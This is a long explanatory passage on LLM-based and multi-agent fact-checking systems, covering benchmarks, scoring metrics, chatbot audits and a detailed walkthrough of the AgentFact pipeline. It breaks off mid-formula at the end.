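# Agent-based LLM systems for fact-checking: planning, retrieval and iterative evidence filtering

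## What does it mean for a language model to check a claim?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the finding with the evidence. Organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and the news agency AFP do this by hand, and can cover only a small share of what politicians say and what circulates on social media. Automated fact-checking means using software for parts of this work. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly built that software on large language models, and some of their systems divide a single fact-check among several models or roles. One plans the check, others search for evidence and discard what does not help, and another reasons over the rest. If the result is uncertain, the system searches again. It is hard to tell how much this division of labour adds over asking one good model for a verdict, partly because published scores measure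 different things.

### How a newsroom does it

PolitiFact is an American site that rates claims by elected officials and others who speak up in politics (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). Its journalists look for claims in transcripts, speeches, press releases and campaign brochures, and take suggestions from readers. They cannot check everything, so they pick what they call "the most newsworthy and significant" statements (quoted in Ballotpedia). A reporter then contacts the speaker and researches the claim. The research can take hours, a few days or longer, and includes talking to academic and industry experts, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia’s Truth-O-Meter work?* The reporter writes the article and suggests a rating on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire.

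According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, an editor then goes through the draft with the reporter, agrees on a rating, and brings it to two other editors. Together they ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker gave any proof, and how PolitiFact has ruled on similar statements. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating.

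Computer scientists have names for most of these steps. Choosing statements is called claim detection. The research becomes evidence retrieval, which newer systems split into planning (deciding what to look up) and evidence filtering (removing or condensing irrelevant or unreliable material). The vote becomes verdict prediction, in which the system labels the claim, for example as "supported" or "refuted". The article becomes an explanation, or justification. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with six stages designed to imitate this human routine.

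These systems do not reproduce every step of human fact-checking. A program that can only search the web cannot phone the speaker or interview an expert. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that human fact-checkers had consulted experts on 30.0% of the 1,000 claims in that year's test. The program can use what an expert would say only if the expert has already put the same information online. Most systems also skip claim detection, because in the tests that researchers use, a fact-checker has already picked the claim. Sometimes an annotator has also added missing context to a sentence like "we have 21 million unemployed".

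### Models, agents and pipelines

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Large language models follow instructions and answer questions, and multimodal ones also accept images. Without outside help, a model can recall only information stored in its parameters during training, which extends up to a date called its knowledge cutoff. Retrieval means fetching documents from outside the model, for instance by a web search, and adding them to its input.

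The simplest way to check a claim with a language model is direct generation, in which one model call produces the verdict from the claim alone or from the claim plus one batch of search results. A pipeline is a sequence of steps (plan, retrieve, filter, reason, explain), each carried out by a model call or a tool. The sequence can be fixed, or it can change in response to earlier results. An agent is a language model that has a set role, can choose actions such as a web search, and can use the results. A system's backbone model is the language model that its agents run on.

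In practice the categories overlap. DEFAME calls a single backbone model at five of its six stages and lets it choose among four tools. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system returns to the planning stage, for at most three rounds. AgentFact, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe in *RW-Post*, has five named agents with separate instructions, but in the published tests one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024, did all the language work. A "multi-agent" system therefore need not use several different models. Both systems differ from direct generation in that an intermediate result can change what the system does next.

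### What the model gets to work with

Xu and colleagues distinguish three test conditions, and a single claim shows how much they differ. On 2 November 2020, Congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". The claim is in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that Cambridge researchers built from published fact-checks.

In a closed-book test, the model receives that sentence, perhaps with the date and speaker, but no outside evidence, so it has to answer from what it learned in training. It may have learned US emissions totals, or it may have seen a fact-check of this very claim, and the score doesn't show which.

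In an evidence-bounded test, the model also receives a fixed set of evidence that people selected or that comes from a human fact-check, so it only has to weigh that evidence. Here the set consists of three questions with answers. According to the answers, gross US emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, about 12% lower, and carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Human annotators labeled the claim "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking".

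In an open-web test, the model receives the claim and must search for evidence itself. A system that looks up only the 2007 and 2017 figures will have accurate data but reach the wrong verdict, because it never searched for the 2018 figure. Much of the difficulty of real fact-checking lies in recognizing that this third search is needed. The gap between a model's closed-book and evidence-bounded scores measures how much good evidence helps it, and the gap between its evidence-bounded and open-web scores measures how much accuracy it loses when it has to find the evidence itself.

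Open-web tests need rules, since the fact-check that supplied the "right" answer is usually online too. Both research groups exclude major fact-checking sites. They draw the line on dates differently: Braun and colleagues admit only pages from before the claim's own date, where that date is available, while Xu and colleagues admit anything from before the fact-check appeared. A news report published in the days between would count as evidence in one test and as leakage in the other. (Leakage is evidence or training data that gives the system the answer.)

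Live searches also cost money and return different pages from month to month. Many tests therefore use a knowledge store, a fixed collection of useful and useless web pages that stands in for the web. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) built one for an open competition on AVeriTeC, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. They ran Google searches based on each claim and on the annotators' questions and answers, searched again with altered names, dates and events to bring in plausible but irrelevant pages, and then added the annotators' own sources. The average claim came with 955 documents of about 6,100 tokens (word fragments) each, or close to six million tokens in all. A system still has to search these documents, but they are certain to include the annotators' evidence, which the open web may not.

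### The main test sets

Much early work used FEVER (2018), whose claims are artificial. People wrote them from Wikipedia sentences, made the false ones by corrupting true ones, and used Wikipedia as the only source of evidence. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) objected that such claims are unlike those journalists check, and built *AVeriTeC* in response. Its fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", covers both honest disagreement between sources and claims that are technically true but mislead by omission. Annotators recorded the evidence for each claim as questions and answers, using web sources from before the claim's date, as far as Google's page dates could show. A second annotator, who saw only those questions and answers, had to reach the same verdict. The dataset excludes claims that failed this check twice.

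Braun and colleagues built ClaimReview2024+ from claims in fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025. GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023, so it could not have memorised the verdicts, but a model with a later cutoff could have. RW-Post pairs each claim with the original social-media post and its image, along with evidence that GPT-4o extracted from the corresponding Snopes article. *AVerImaTeC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies AVeriTeC's question-and-answer design to claims that combine text and images.

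| Test set | Claims | Verdict labels | Where the claims come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 4,568, plus new test sets of 1,215 (2024) and 1,000 (2025) | supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | 50 fact-checking organisations; text only |
| ClaimReview2024+ | 300 (160 text, 140 with image) | supported, refuted, misleading, not enough information | organisations such as Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP |
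| RW-Post | 1,520, plus 218 harder "mixture" or "outdated" cases | true, false, unproven | Snopes articles, 2017–2024 |
| AVerImaTeC | 1,297, all with images | same four as AVeriTeC | fact-checking articles |

Journalists tend to check statements that look false, so most claims in the test sets are refuted. In AVeriTeC's original test set, 62.0% of claims are refuted. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78.1% of AVerImaTeC's test claims and 95.3% of its training claims are refuted.

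### Counting correct verdicts

That imbalance makes accuracy, the share of claims that get the right label, a misleading score. If a test has 100 claims, of which 90 are refuted, 5 are supported and 5 lack enough evidence, a program that labels every claim "refuted" without reading anything is 90% accurate.

The usual remedy starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the claims given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that get it. F1 combines them:

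$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The program that always prints "refuted" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1 on the refuted class, so its F1 there is about 0.95. Its F1 on the other two classes is 0 because it never labels those claims correctly. Weighted F1 averages the three values in proportion to class size, which gives 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Macro-F1 weights the classes equally, which gives 0.95 divided by 3, or about 0.32.

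Now suppose a second system attempts the task. It labels 76 of the 90 refuted claims correctly and splits the other 14 evenly between the other two labels. In each of the two small classes, it labels 4 of the 5 claims correctly and the fifth as refuted.

| | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | 90% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| System that tries | 84% | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The useless program has the higher accuracy, the two programs have nearly the same weighted F1, and the other program has about twice the macro-F1. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, warns that standard classification scores can mislead when labels are imbalanced. The problem also affects real benchmarks. In AVeriTeC's development set, 305 of 500 claims are refuted, so a program that always answers "refuted" scores 61%. On the same set, *ClaimCheck*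 (2025) reports 53.2% for GPT-4o answering without evidence.

A drawback of macro-F1 is that a handful of claims can change it noticeably. If the second system had called one more supported claim refuted, its macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.63 to 0.60. AVerImaTeC's test set has about seven claims in its rarest class.

### Counting a verdict only when the evidence is good

None of these scores measures whether the system had any grounds for its answer. For example, Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to check a claim about the vitamin content of a cup of dandelion greens. The model correctly answered "supported", but it cited a statement from the US Department of Agriculture that does not exist.

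Their remedy, the AVeriTeC score, gives credit for a correct verdict only if the evidence also passes a threshold. A system submits its evidence as questions and answers, of which the first ten count. A word-matching measure called METEOR rates how closely each submitted pair resembles each of the annotators' pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and the evidence score is that total divided by the number of annotators' pairs:

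$$u = \frac{1}{|Y|}\,\max_{X} \sum_{\hat{y}} \sum_{y \in Y} f(\hat{y}, y)\, X(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here $Y$ is the set of annotators' pairs, $\hat{y}$ runs over the submitted pairs, $f$ is the METEOR score, and $X$ is 1 if the algorithm matches the two pairs and 0 otherwise. The verdict counts only if $u$ is at least 0.25; otherwise the claim scores zero.

The emissions claim has three reference pairs. If a system's best matches score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they sum to 0.9, so $u$ is 0.3 and the verdict counts. A system that found only the 2007 figure, with a match of 0.5, would get a $u$ of 0.17 and no credit even if its label were right. The metric deliberately divides by the number of reference pairs rather than submitted pairs, so that extra evidence doesn't lower the score, which leaves room for background questions.

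When two sets of annotators independently researched the same 100 claims, the overlap between their questions and answers averaged only 0.22, below the 0.25 bar, often because they had used different sources to reach the same verdict. Word overlap is a crude test of evidence, and Akhtar and colleagues dropped it for the 2025 competition. Instead, they had a language model break the annotators' evidence into single facts and judge whether the system's evidence supported each one. The share of supported facts, a recall score, had to exceed 0.5.

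AVerImaTeC's competition uses a related recall score, with Google's open model Gemma-3-27B as judge and a threshold of 0.3. If the annotators' evidence includes an image, the system's image must also score at least 8 out of 10 for similarity. A system that recovers one of three reference items has a recall of 0.33, which is enough for AVerImaTeC but below the 0.5 that AVeriTeC has required since 2025.

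The winning AVeriTeC scores of 63% in 2024 and 33.17% in 2025 are not directly comparable. The organisers changed the evidence measure and the test claims, and they required 2025 entrants to run open-weight models on a single GPU and average no more than a minute per claim.

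## How well does one model do when asked directly?

The baseline for judging a pipeline is the score of a single model that receives a claim and returns a label. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, ran this test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The claims came from PolitiFact's archive, from its launch in 2007 to October 2024. Each model saw the claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to pick one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information". The main comparison covers the 6,137 claims for which every model returned a usable answer.

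### Six ratings and no evidence

The standard models (those without search or a special reasoning mode) scored a macro-F1 between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Guessing at random among six equally common labels would score about 0.17, so some of these models did no better than chance.

Models score low partly because PolitiFact's scale has several degrees of truth and falsehood. PolitiFact gave a rating of False to a Facebook claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. It gave a lower rating, Pants on Fire, to a claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". A model that swaps those two ratings gets no credit for either, just like a model that rates both True. The task is easier with only two labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts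 once the experimenters had merged them into true and false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% on True claims to 47% on Mostly True ones. The low macro-F1 scores therefore mean that models cannot reproduce PolitiFact's gradations from memory, a narrower failure than being unable to tell true from false.

Reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer, did little better. Those that improved on the standard model from the same company gained 0.06 on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. One would expect this if the models lack information, because more reasoning steps cannot supply a budget figure that the model never stored.

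### What built-in search turned up

Some of the 15 models could search the web on their own. With search, GPT-4o gained 0.50 in macro-F1 and GPT-4o mini gained 0.35, far more than reasoning ever added. The Gemini models did worse with search than without it. They almost never cited a page (Gemini 2.0 Flash gave links in 14 answers out of more than 6,000). DeVerna and colleagues suspect that these models failed to retrieve anything useful. So a search tool doesn't guarantee better fact-checking, and much depends on the queries a model writes and how it uses the results.

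The GPT gains should be heavily discounted, though, because GPT-4o's search version linked directly to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and the smaller version did so in 44%. PolitiFact was the most cited site for both, and FactCheck.org and Snopes also ranked high. All of those pages would count as leakage under the rules that Braun and colleagues or Xu and colleagues apply to open-web tests. DeVerna and colleagues left them in because they wanted to know how the products perform for ordinary users. That is a fair question, but a different one from whether a model can check a claim that nobody has checked yet.

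They also scored the political leaning of the cited sites from -1 to +1, based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared each site's links on Twitter from 2011 to 2022. The citations clustered around -0.3, on the Democratic side, among sites with top reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. The tilt remained when they excluded PolitiFact. Because the measure is based on who shares a site and not on what the site publishes, it cannot separate a biased choice of sources from a difference in what each party's supporters like to share.

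### Summaries with the verdict attached

The paper's main result comes from a third condition. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise PolitiFact's articles, stored 24,451 summaries in a searchable database, and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning to the claim. Macro-F1 rose by 233% on average. The percentage is so large partly because the scores started low (a 233% rise would take a score of 0.25 to about 0.83), but the final scores were also high, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 reaching 0.89.

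Each summary, however, ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict:" and the rating. The database also contained the article about every claim in the test, and the search ranked the right one in the top six 98% of the time. A model could score well by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying its last line. This condition tests whether a model can look up an existing fact-check and shows very little about how the model would handle a new claim.

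DeVerna and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information and not by their reasoning over it. The experiment cannot support that, because the models never had to reason from evidence to a rating. Two further runs would help, one with only the verdict line deleted from the summary and one with the matching article removed but its neighbours kept. The second would roughly match the position of a fact-checker who has a good archive and a new claim.

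Lookup is still useful because politicians repeat themselves and old hoaxes come back. A tool that reliably matched a statement to a published check would save readers time. The task also turned out to be harder than the word "copying" suggests. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, gained only 0.26 even when it was given the answer.

### The same model with and without evidence

Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on the 1,268 test claims of RW-Post. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the text of each claim and its social-media post, then repeated the test, adding the evidence the Snopes fact-checkers had used. Accuracy rose from 30.6% to 84.5%, and macro-F1 from 26.3 to 67.8 on a scale of 100.

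The result for false claims is the most striking. Closed-book, the model's recall on them was 7.5%, so it caught seven or eight in every 100. With evidence, recall was 84.0%. The published recall, F1 and accuracy figures together fix how often the model chose each label, and working back from them gives these approximate counts:

| Label | Claims that deserve it | Closed-book: times chosen | Closed-book: correct | With evidence: times chosen | With evidence: correct |
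|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 815 | 65 | 60 | 715 | 685 |
| True | 380 | 740 | 290 | 460 | 365 |
| Unproven | 70 | 465 | 35 | 90 | 20 |

Without evidence, GPT-4o-mini labelled just over half of the false claims as true. Labelling every claim false would have been right about 64% of the time, twice as often as the model. Nearly half of the model's errors, though, were "unproven" labels on claims that Snopes had settled, and a careful person who saw only the post might have given the same answer. The other errors are harder to excuse because the model endorsed claims without grounds.

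Evidence did not help on unproven claims, where recall fell from 49.3% to 31.0%. Once it had sources to read, the model mostly answered true or false, even where Snopes had found the sources inconclusive. The test had only about 70 unproven claims, so the drop amounts to about 13 changed answers, but overconfidence about thin evidence is a serious problem in a fact-checker.

Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-Chat, received the same evidence and reached only 47.9% and 44.0% accuracy, with recall on false claims below 30%. These results are weak evidence about current open models, because both models are small and old, and Xu and colleagues could score only the half of Qwen's answers that followed the required format. Still, both models had the information and got most of the false claims wrong, which suggests that access to information is not the whole problem.

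Adding the post's image changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy little, from 30.6% to 34.5% without evidence and from 84.5% to 83.8% with evidence. Yet Xu and colleagues' annotators judged that the post offered the image as direct proof in 87% of the claims they reviewed. One case suggests why the image helped so little. A post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. The photograph is real, but it shows convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. The original Getty Images caption gives the year and identifies the people, but the picture itself does not, so a model has to find the caption to refute the post.

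In the evidence-bounded test, a Snopes journalist had already found the evidence, so the 84.5% is best read as an estimate of how well GPT-4o-mini weighs evidence it is given. AgentFact, which runs on the same model but has to search the web, reached 57.8%. The estimate may also be somewhat high, because evidence taken from an article that already gives a verdict will tend to support that verdict.

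### Chatbots in 2026

GPT-4o-mini and the models in the PolitiFact test are now generations old. Several tests from 2026 cover newer products, but in most of them the chatbots answer questions and do not give a verdict on a fixed scale.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude), which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened correctly, accurately analysed the premise or its sources anywhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion.

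The chatbots' answers were fully right about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*, counts 12 outright failures among 180 answers, which leaves some 30 that were partly right. In one of these, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine. The answer did mention that no official source confirmed the numbers, but only in its sixth paragraph.

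Ordinary search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages. The chatbots did better, even though NPR used a lenient standard for the search engines, failing a page only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% the year before. The drop from 35% to 12 out of 180 may partly reflect real improvement, but the two tests used different questions and a different mix of chatbots, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

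Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, put the claims it was investigating to several models over five months and recorded 39 major errors. This count doesn't give an error rate, and some of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, were already old. Full Fact used developer APIs, so users of the consumer apps may have seen different answers. Many of the errors concern pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and Grok mistook footage of a fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv. This fits the RW-Post result that looking at an image does little to establish where it came from.

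When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its own articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the Artemis image real. A published fact-check evidently helps only if the model finds it, but fact-checks do seem to help on average. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that none had. The 17-point gap is a rough measure of how much chatbots rely on work human fact-checkers have already done. It is also a reason to distrust any score from a test in which the fact-checks are online.

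*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the second project from the charity Full Fact, measures whether answers stay right. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support, and scored the answers by hand. Many were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The weak points were outdated policies and figures given as current, and rules from one part of the UK given as if they applied in all four nations. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, describes a similar problem in the United States, where a study found that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or out of date. Testing models on a fixed set of archived claims, each with one settled rating, would miss most errors of this kind.

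### One question, several searches

GPT-4o-mini's test on RW-Post was strictly direct generation, but that term hardly fits the chatbots in the NPR test. A current assistant can turn a single question into its own search queries, read the results and write an answer with links. Google told NPR that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can run several related searches in the background and combine what they find. Some answers also assess the sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. These products look like one model to the user, but they carry out the retrieval, filtering and reasoning steps of a pipeline.

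Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better response if the user asks them to look at the evidence again.

These hidden steps have the same weaknesses as visible ones. In NPR's test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Caulfield has seen a chatbot find a debunk that existed only in Turkish, but Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for news from elsewhere. They cited English Wikipedia more than any other source.

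The developer of a pipeline can ban fact-checking sites, reject pages published after the claim, and log every query. With a commercial assistant, the company controls these steps and can change them at any time. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, so nobody can rerun that part of the test.

If a pipeline that searches the web beats a model that cannot, most of the margin may come from search. To isolate the value of planning and filtering, researchers have to compare the pipeline with its own backbone model, given the same search tool, the same date limits and a plain instruction to check the claim.

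## How does a multi-agent fact-checker get from claim to verdict?

AgentFact is a good system to examine in detail because its developers published the agents' prompts, the stopping rules, and an ablation experiment, which removes one component at a time to measure how much the score falls. *Multimodal Fact-Checking* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, December 2025) describes the system and gives the numerical settings of its loop, which the revised account, *RW-Post* (May 2026), leaves out.

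### Five roles

| Agent | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | the claim and post, plus the earlier reasoning if a first plan failed | reasoning steps, a validation list and a search list |
| Text retriever | the two lists | summaries of relevant web pages, each with a reliability label |
| Image analyst | the claim, the post's text and its image | scores for tampering, miscaptioning and AI generation |
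| Reasoner | the claim, post text, plan, evidence and image scores | findings for each step, the evidence used, a verdict, and a confidence from 1 to 5 |
| Explainer | everything the other agents produced | the final verdict, a short explanation, and key points that cite evidence by number |

Xu and colleagues illustrate the roles with a post that complained about litter in London's Hyde Park after 420, a cannabis event, and mentioned that Extinction Rebellion climate protesters were nearby. The claim to check was that the photograph shows rubbish the protesters had left. The planner wrote three steps: find where the photograph came from, confirm that Extinction Rebellion held an event in the park, and establish who was responsible for cleaning up.

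It also filled in the two lists, which hold up to three items each. The validation list contains statements to check, which go to the search engine unchanged. Here its only entry was the claim itself. The search list contains information that the plan needs, such as "Extinction Rebellion event in Hyde Park", and the text retriever turns each entry into a query.

One plan therefore leads to at most six searches. The revised paper uses ten results per search, so a plan can return up to 60 pages. The retriever extracts and condenses the content relevant to the query, then labels each source as reliable, unreliable, satire or unsure. Xu and colleagues added the labels after models in early trials often overlooked how trustworthy a source was. The prompt for this step includes only a web address, so the label presumably depends on what GPT-4o-mini, the backbone model, learned about the site in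 training.

To prevent leakage, the system discards pages whose address contains a name such as "snopes" or "politifact", but newspaper articles with the same information can still get through. In the Hyde Park case, one of the three pieces of evidence was a Guardian story about a hoax photo used to accuse Australian protesters of leaving rubbish behind.

The image analyst starts with a reverse image search, which finds copies of a picture and similar pictures on the web. It keeps near-identical images and different images of the same event, and drops unrelated ones. It then compares the post's image with the remaining images for signs of tampering, and compares the claim with the text of the pages where the images appeared to produce a "miscaption rate". A rate of 0 to 20 means that the image supports the claim. A rate of 90 to 100, such as the Hyde Park photograph's 90, means that the image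 is unrelated to the claim or contradicts it.

Images of the same event or place are hard to judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EviScene* that material about the same person or place may come from a different year, activity or stage of an event, so a match alone cannot support a verdict. AgentFact's prompt asks the model to compare dates and locations, but Xu and colleagues found that the model often checked only whether a page's wording resembled the claim, and sometimes accepted advertisements as evidence.

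A separate program, DIRE, estimates whether the image is AI-generated. Such detectors need replacing as image generators change. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, tested several detectors on 300 fake and 300 real images. UnivFD (2023) was right 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing and the 66% that GPT-5-mini scored without a tool. DFFreq (2026) reached 94%. They did not test DIRE, but a pipeline that passes a detector's score to its reasoner on every claim also passes on the detector's mistakes.

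The reasoner restates the claim and works through the plan step by step, noting which evidence it used or that it found none. Xu and colleagues instruct it not to treat the post as evidence and not to call a claim false just because evidence is absent. GPT-4o-mini did not always follow these instructions. One true test claim was that a photograph genuinely shows Bono, Paul McCartney and Freddie Mercury performing together at the Live Aid concert in 1985. AgentFact established that all three had performed that day, found no text saying they were on stage together, and labelled the claim false. Under its instructions, the verdict should have been "unproven" at worst. The proof was in a video and Getty photographs, but the text retriever works only with text.

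The same prompt lets the reasoner add evidence from its own knowledge, with a source and a link. This is questionable because a model can invent a citation, as gpt-3.5-turbo did for the dandelion greens. It can also draw on a fact-check from its training data, which the address filter cannot catch.

The explainer is prompted to assess the claim afresh and produce the final label, as well as explain it. The verdict that ends the search therefore comes from a different model call than the verdict the user reads, and the two could disagree.

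### The loop

In the 2025 version, two copies of the reasoner take turns. A temporary reasoner reads each new batch of evidence and passes on the items that helped its reasoning. A cumulative reasoner then judges the claim from everything that has been passed on so far. In outline:

```
reliable, useful = [], []
verdict, confidence, steps = "unproven", 0, 0
images = image_analyst(claim, post)        # runs alongside the text search

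repeat:
    plan, to_validate, to_search = planner(claim, post, reasoning so far)
    for item in to_validate + to_search:
        reliable += text_retriever(item)   # search, filter, summarise, label
        if reliable holds at least 3 items:
            batch = items taken out of reliable
            useful += temporary_reasoner(claim, plan, batch)
            if useful has grown:
                verdict, confidence = cumulative_reasoner(claim, plan, useful, images)
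            steps += 1
            if (verdict != "unproven" and confidence > 4) or steps == 12:
                return explainer(claim, post, useful, images, reasoning so far)
```

The outer loop repeats only if both lists run out without a confident verdict. The planner then receives the reasoning so far and writes a new plan, which can change what the system looks for.

The stopping rule used by Xu and colleagues requires a confidence score above 4 on a five-point scale, so only a 5 qualifies. But the model assigns the score itself and can give a 5 after the first batch of three items, leaving the remaining items on the lists unsearched. For the claim about US greenhouse emissions, the system could stop before the search that finds the 2018 rise.

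The limit of 12 applies to reasoning steps, not searches. The reasoners do not start until three items have arrived, so the loop as described has no cap on the number of plans for a claim with almost no coverage on the web.

### An invented claim in two rounds

The claim, places, web pages and model's answers in this example are invented. A post shows a photograph of a flooded square, where a bus is stranded beside a fountain, with the text "Orrin dam is GONE. Talbeck this morning." The claim to check is that the photograph shows Talbeck's market square under water after the Orrin dam burst in May 2024.

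The image analyst finds one near-identical picture, on a hotel website that describes the square but gives no date. It reports a low score for tampering and a miscaption rate of 40, which means "generally aligned but missing context" in AgentFact's scoring guide. Meanwhile, the planner decides to check whether the dam failed and whether the town flooded that month.

| Round | Item on the lists | Evidence found | Does the temporary reasoner pass it on? |
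|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The Orrin dam burst in May 2024" (validation) | E1: a blog on the history of the dam; source unsure | no |
| 1 | Condition of the Orrin dam in May 2024 | E2: a water authority notice that engineers opened the gates on 12 May; reliable | yes |
| 1 | Flooding in Talbeck in May 2024 | E3: a local broadcaster's report of flooded cellars after heavy rain; reliable | yes |
| 2 | Date of the photograph of the flooded square | E4: a newspaper gallery from August 2011, captioned "bus stranded by the fountain, Talbeck"; reliable | yes |
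| 2 | Inspections of the dam after 12 May 2024 | E5: an engineers' report that the dam is intact; reliable. E6: a page on boating on the reservoir; unsure | E5 only |
| 2 | Earlier floods in Talbeck | not searched | |

In the first round, the pool reaches three items only after the last search. The cumulative reasoner now has E2 and E3. The authority released water and the town had some flooding, so the post might exaggerate a real event, and nothing dates the photograph. The reasoner therefore returns "unproven" with a confidence of 3. Both lists are empty, so the planner writes a new plan to find the date of the photograph and the state of the dam after 12 May. It leaves the validation list empty, as the prompt allows.

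In the second round, the pool holds three items after two searches, and the temporary reasoner forwards E4 and E5 to the cumulative reasoner. The cumulative reasoner, which still has E2 and E3, returns "false" with a confidence of 5. The loop ends after two of the 12 permitted steps, and the third search does not run. The explainer writes that the dam did not burst and that the photograph dates from 2011, citing E4 and E5.

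Direct generation from one batch of search results would have been limited to the first round's evidence. The multi-agent system was useful here because it detected that the photograph had no date and searched again for one.

The text retriever found the gallery by its caption, but no agent compared the newspaper's photograph with the one in the post. A careful person would compare them, since buses can get stuck beside the same fountain in two different floods. The outcome also depended on the cumulative reasoner not being too confident in the first round. If it had taken the open gates as proof that the dam held and returned "false" with a confidence of 5, the label would have been right, but the check would not have found where the photograph came from.

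### Removing one part at a time

Xu and colleagues tested AgentFact on RW-Post, removing one of four components at a time. They used an earlier version without source-reliability labels, and they warn against comparing its absolute scores with their main results.

| Version | Accuracy | Drop (points) | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.0% | | 0.629 | 0.489 |
| Without planner | 52.7% | 4.3 | 0.593 | 0.470 |
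| Without image analyst | 53.4% | 3.6 | 0.603 | 0.468 |
| Without text retriever | 37.3% | 19.7 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| Without temporary reasoner | 54.1% | 2.9 | 0.611 | 0.473 |

Text retrieval matters far more than any other part of the system. Without it, the system gets only 37.3% of claims right, even with its planner, reverse image search and reasoners. GPT-4o-mini alone, given the claim, post and image but no evidence, got 34.5% right on the revised test set. The two sets of claims differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that the other components add little without retrieved text.

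Always answering "false" would get about 64% accuracy on the revised test set, higher than the full system, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.26, lower than the full system's.

The three smaller drops, between 2.9 and 4.3 points, might be due to chance. That depends on how many claims the ablation used, which is not reported. The main test had 1,436 claims in the 2025 version and 1,268 in the revision. If the ablation used a smaller sample to save money, as Xu and colleagues did with two other datasets, the margins below would be wider.

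The standard error of an accuracy score, a measure of how much it would vary from one random set of claims to another, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

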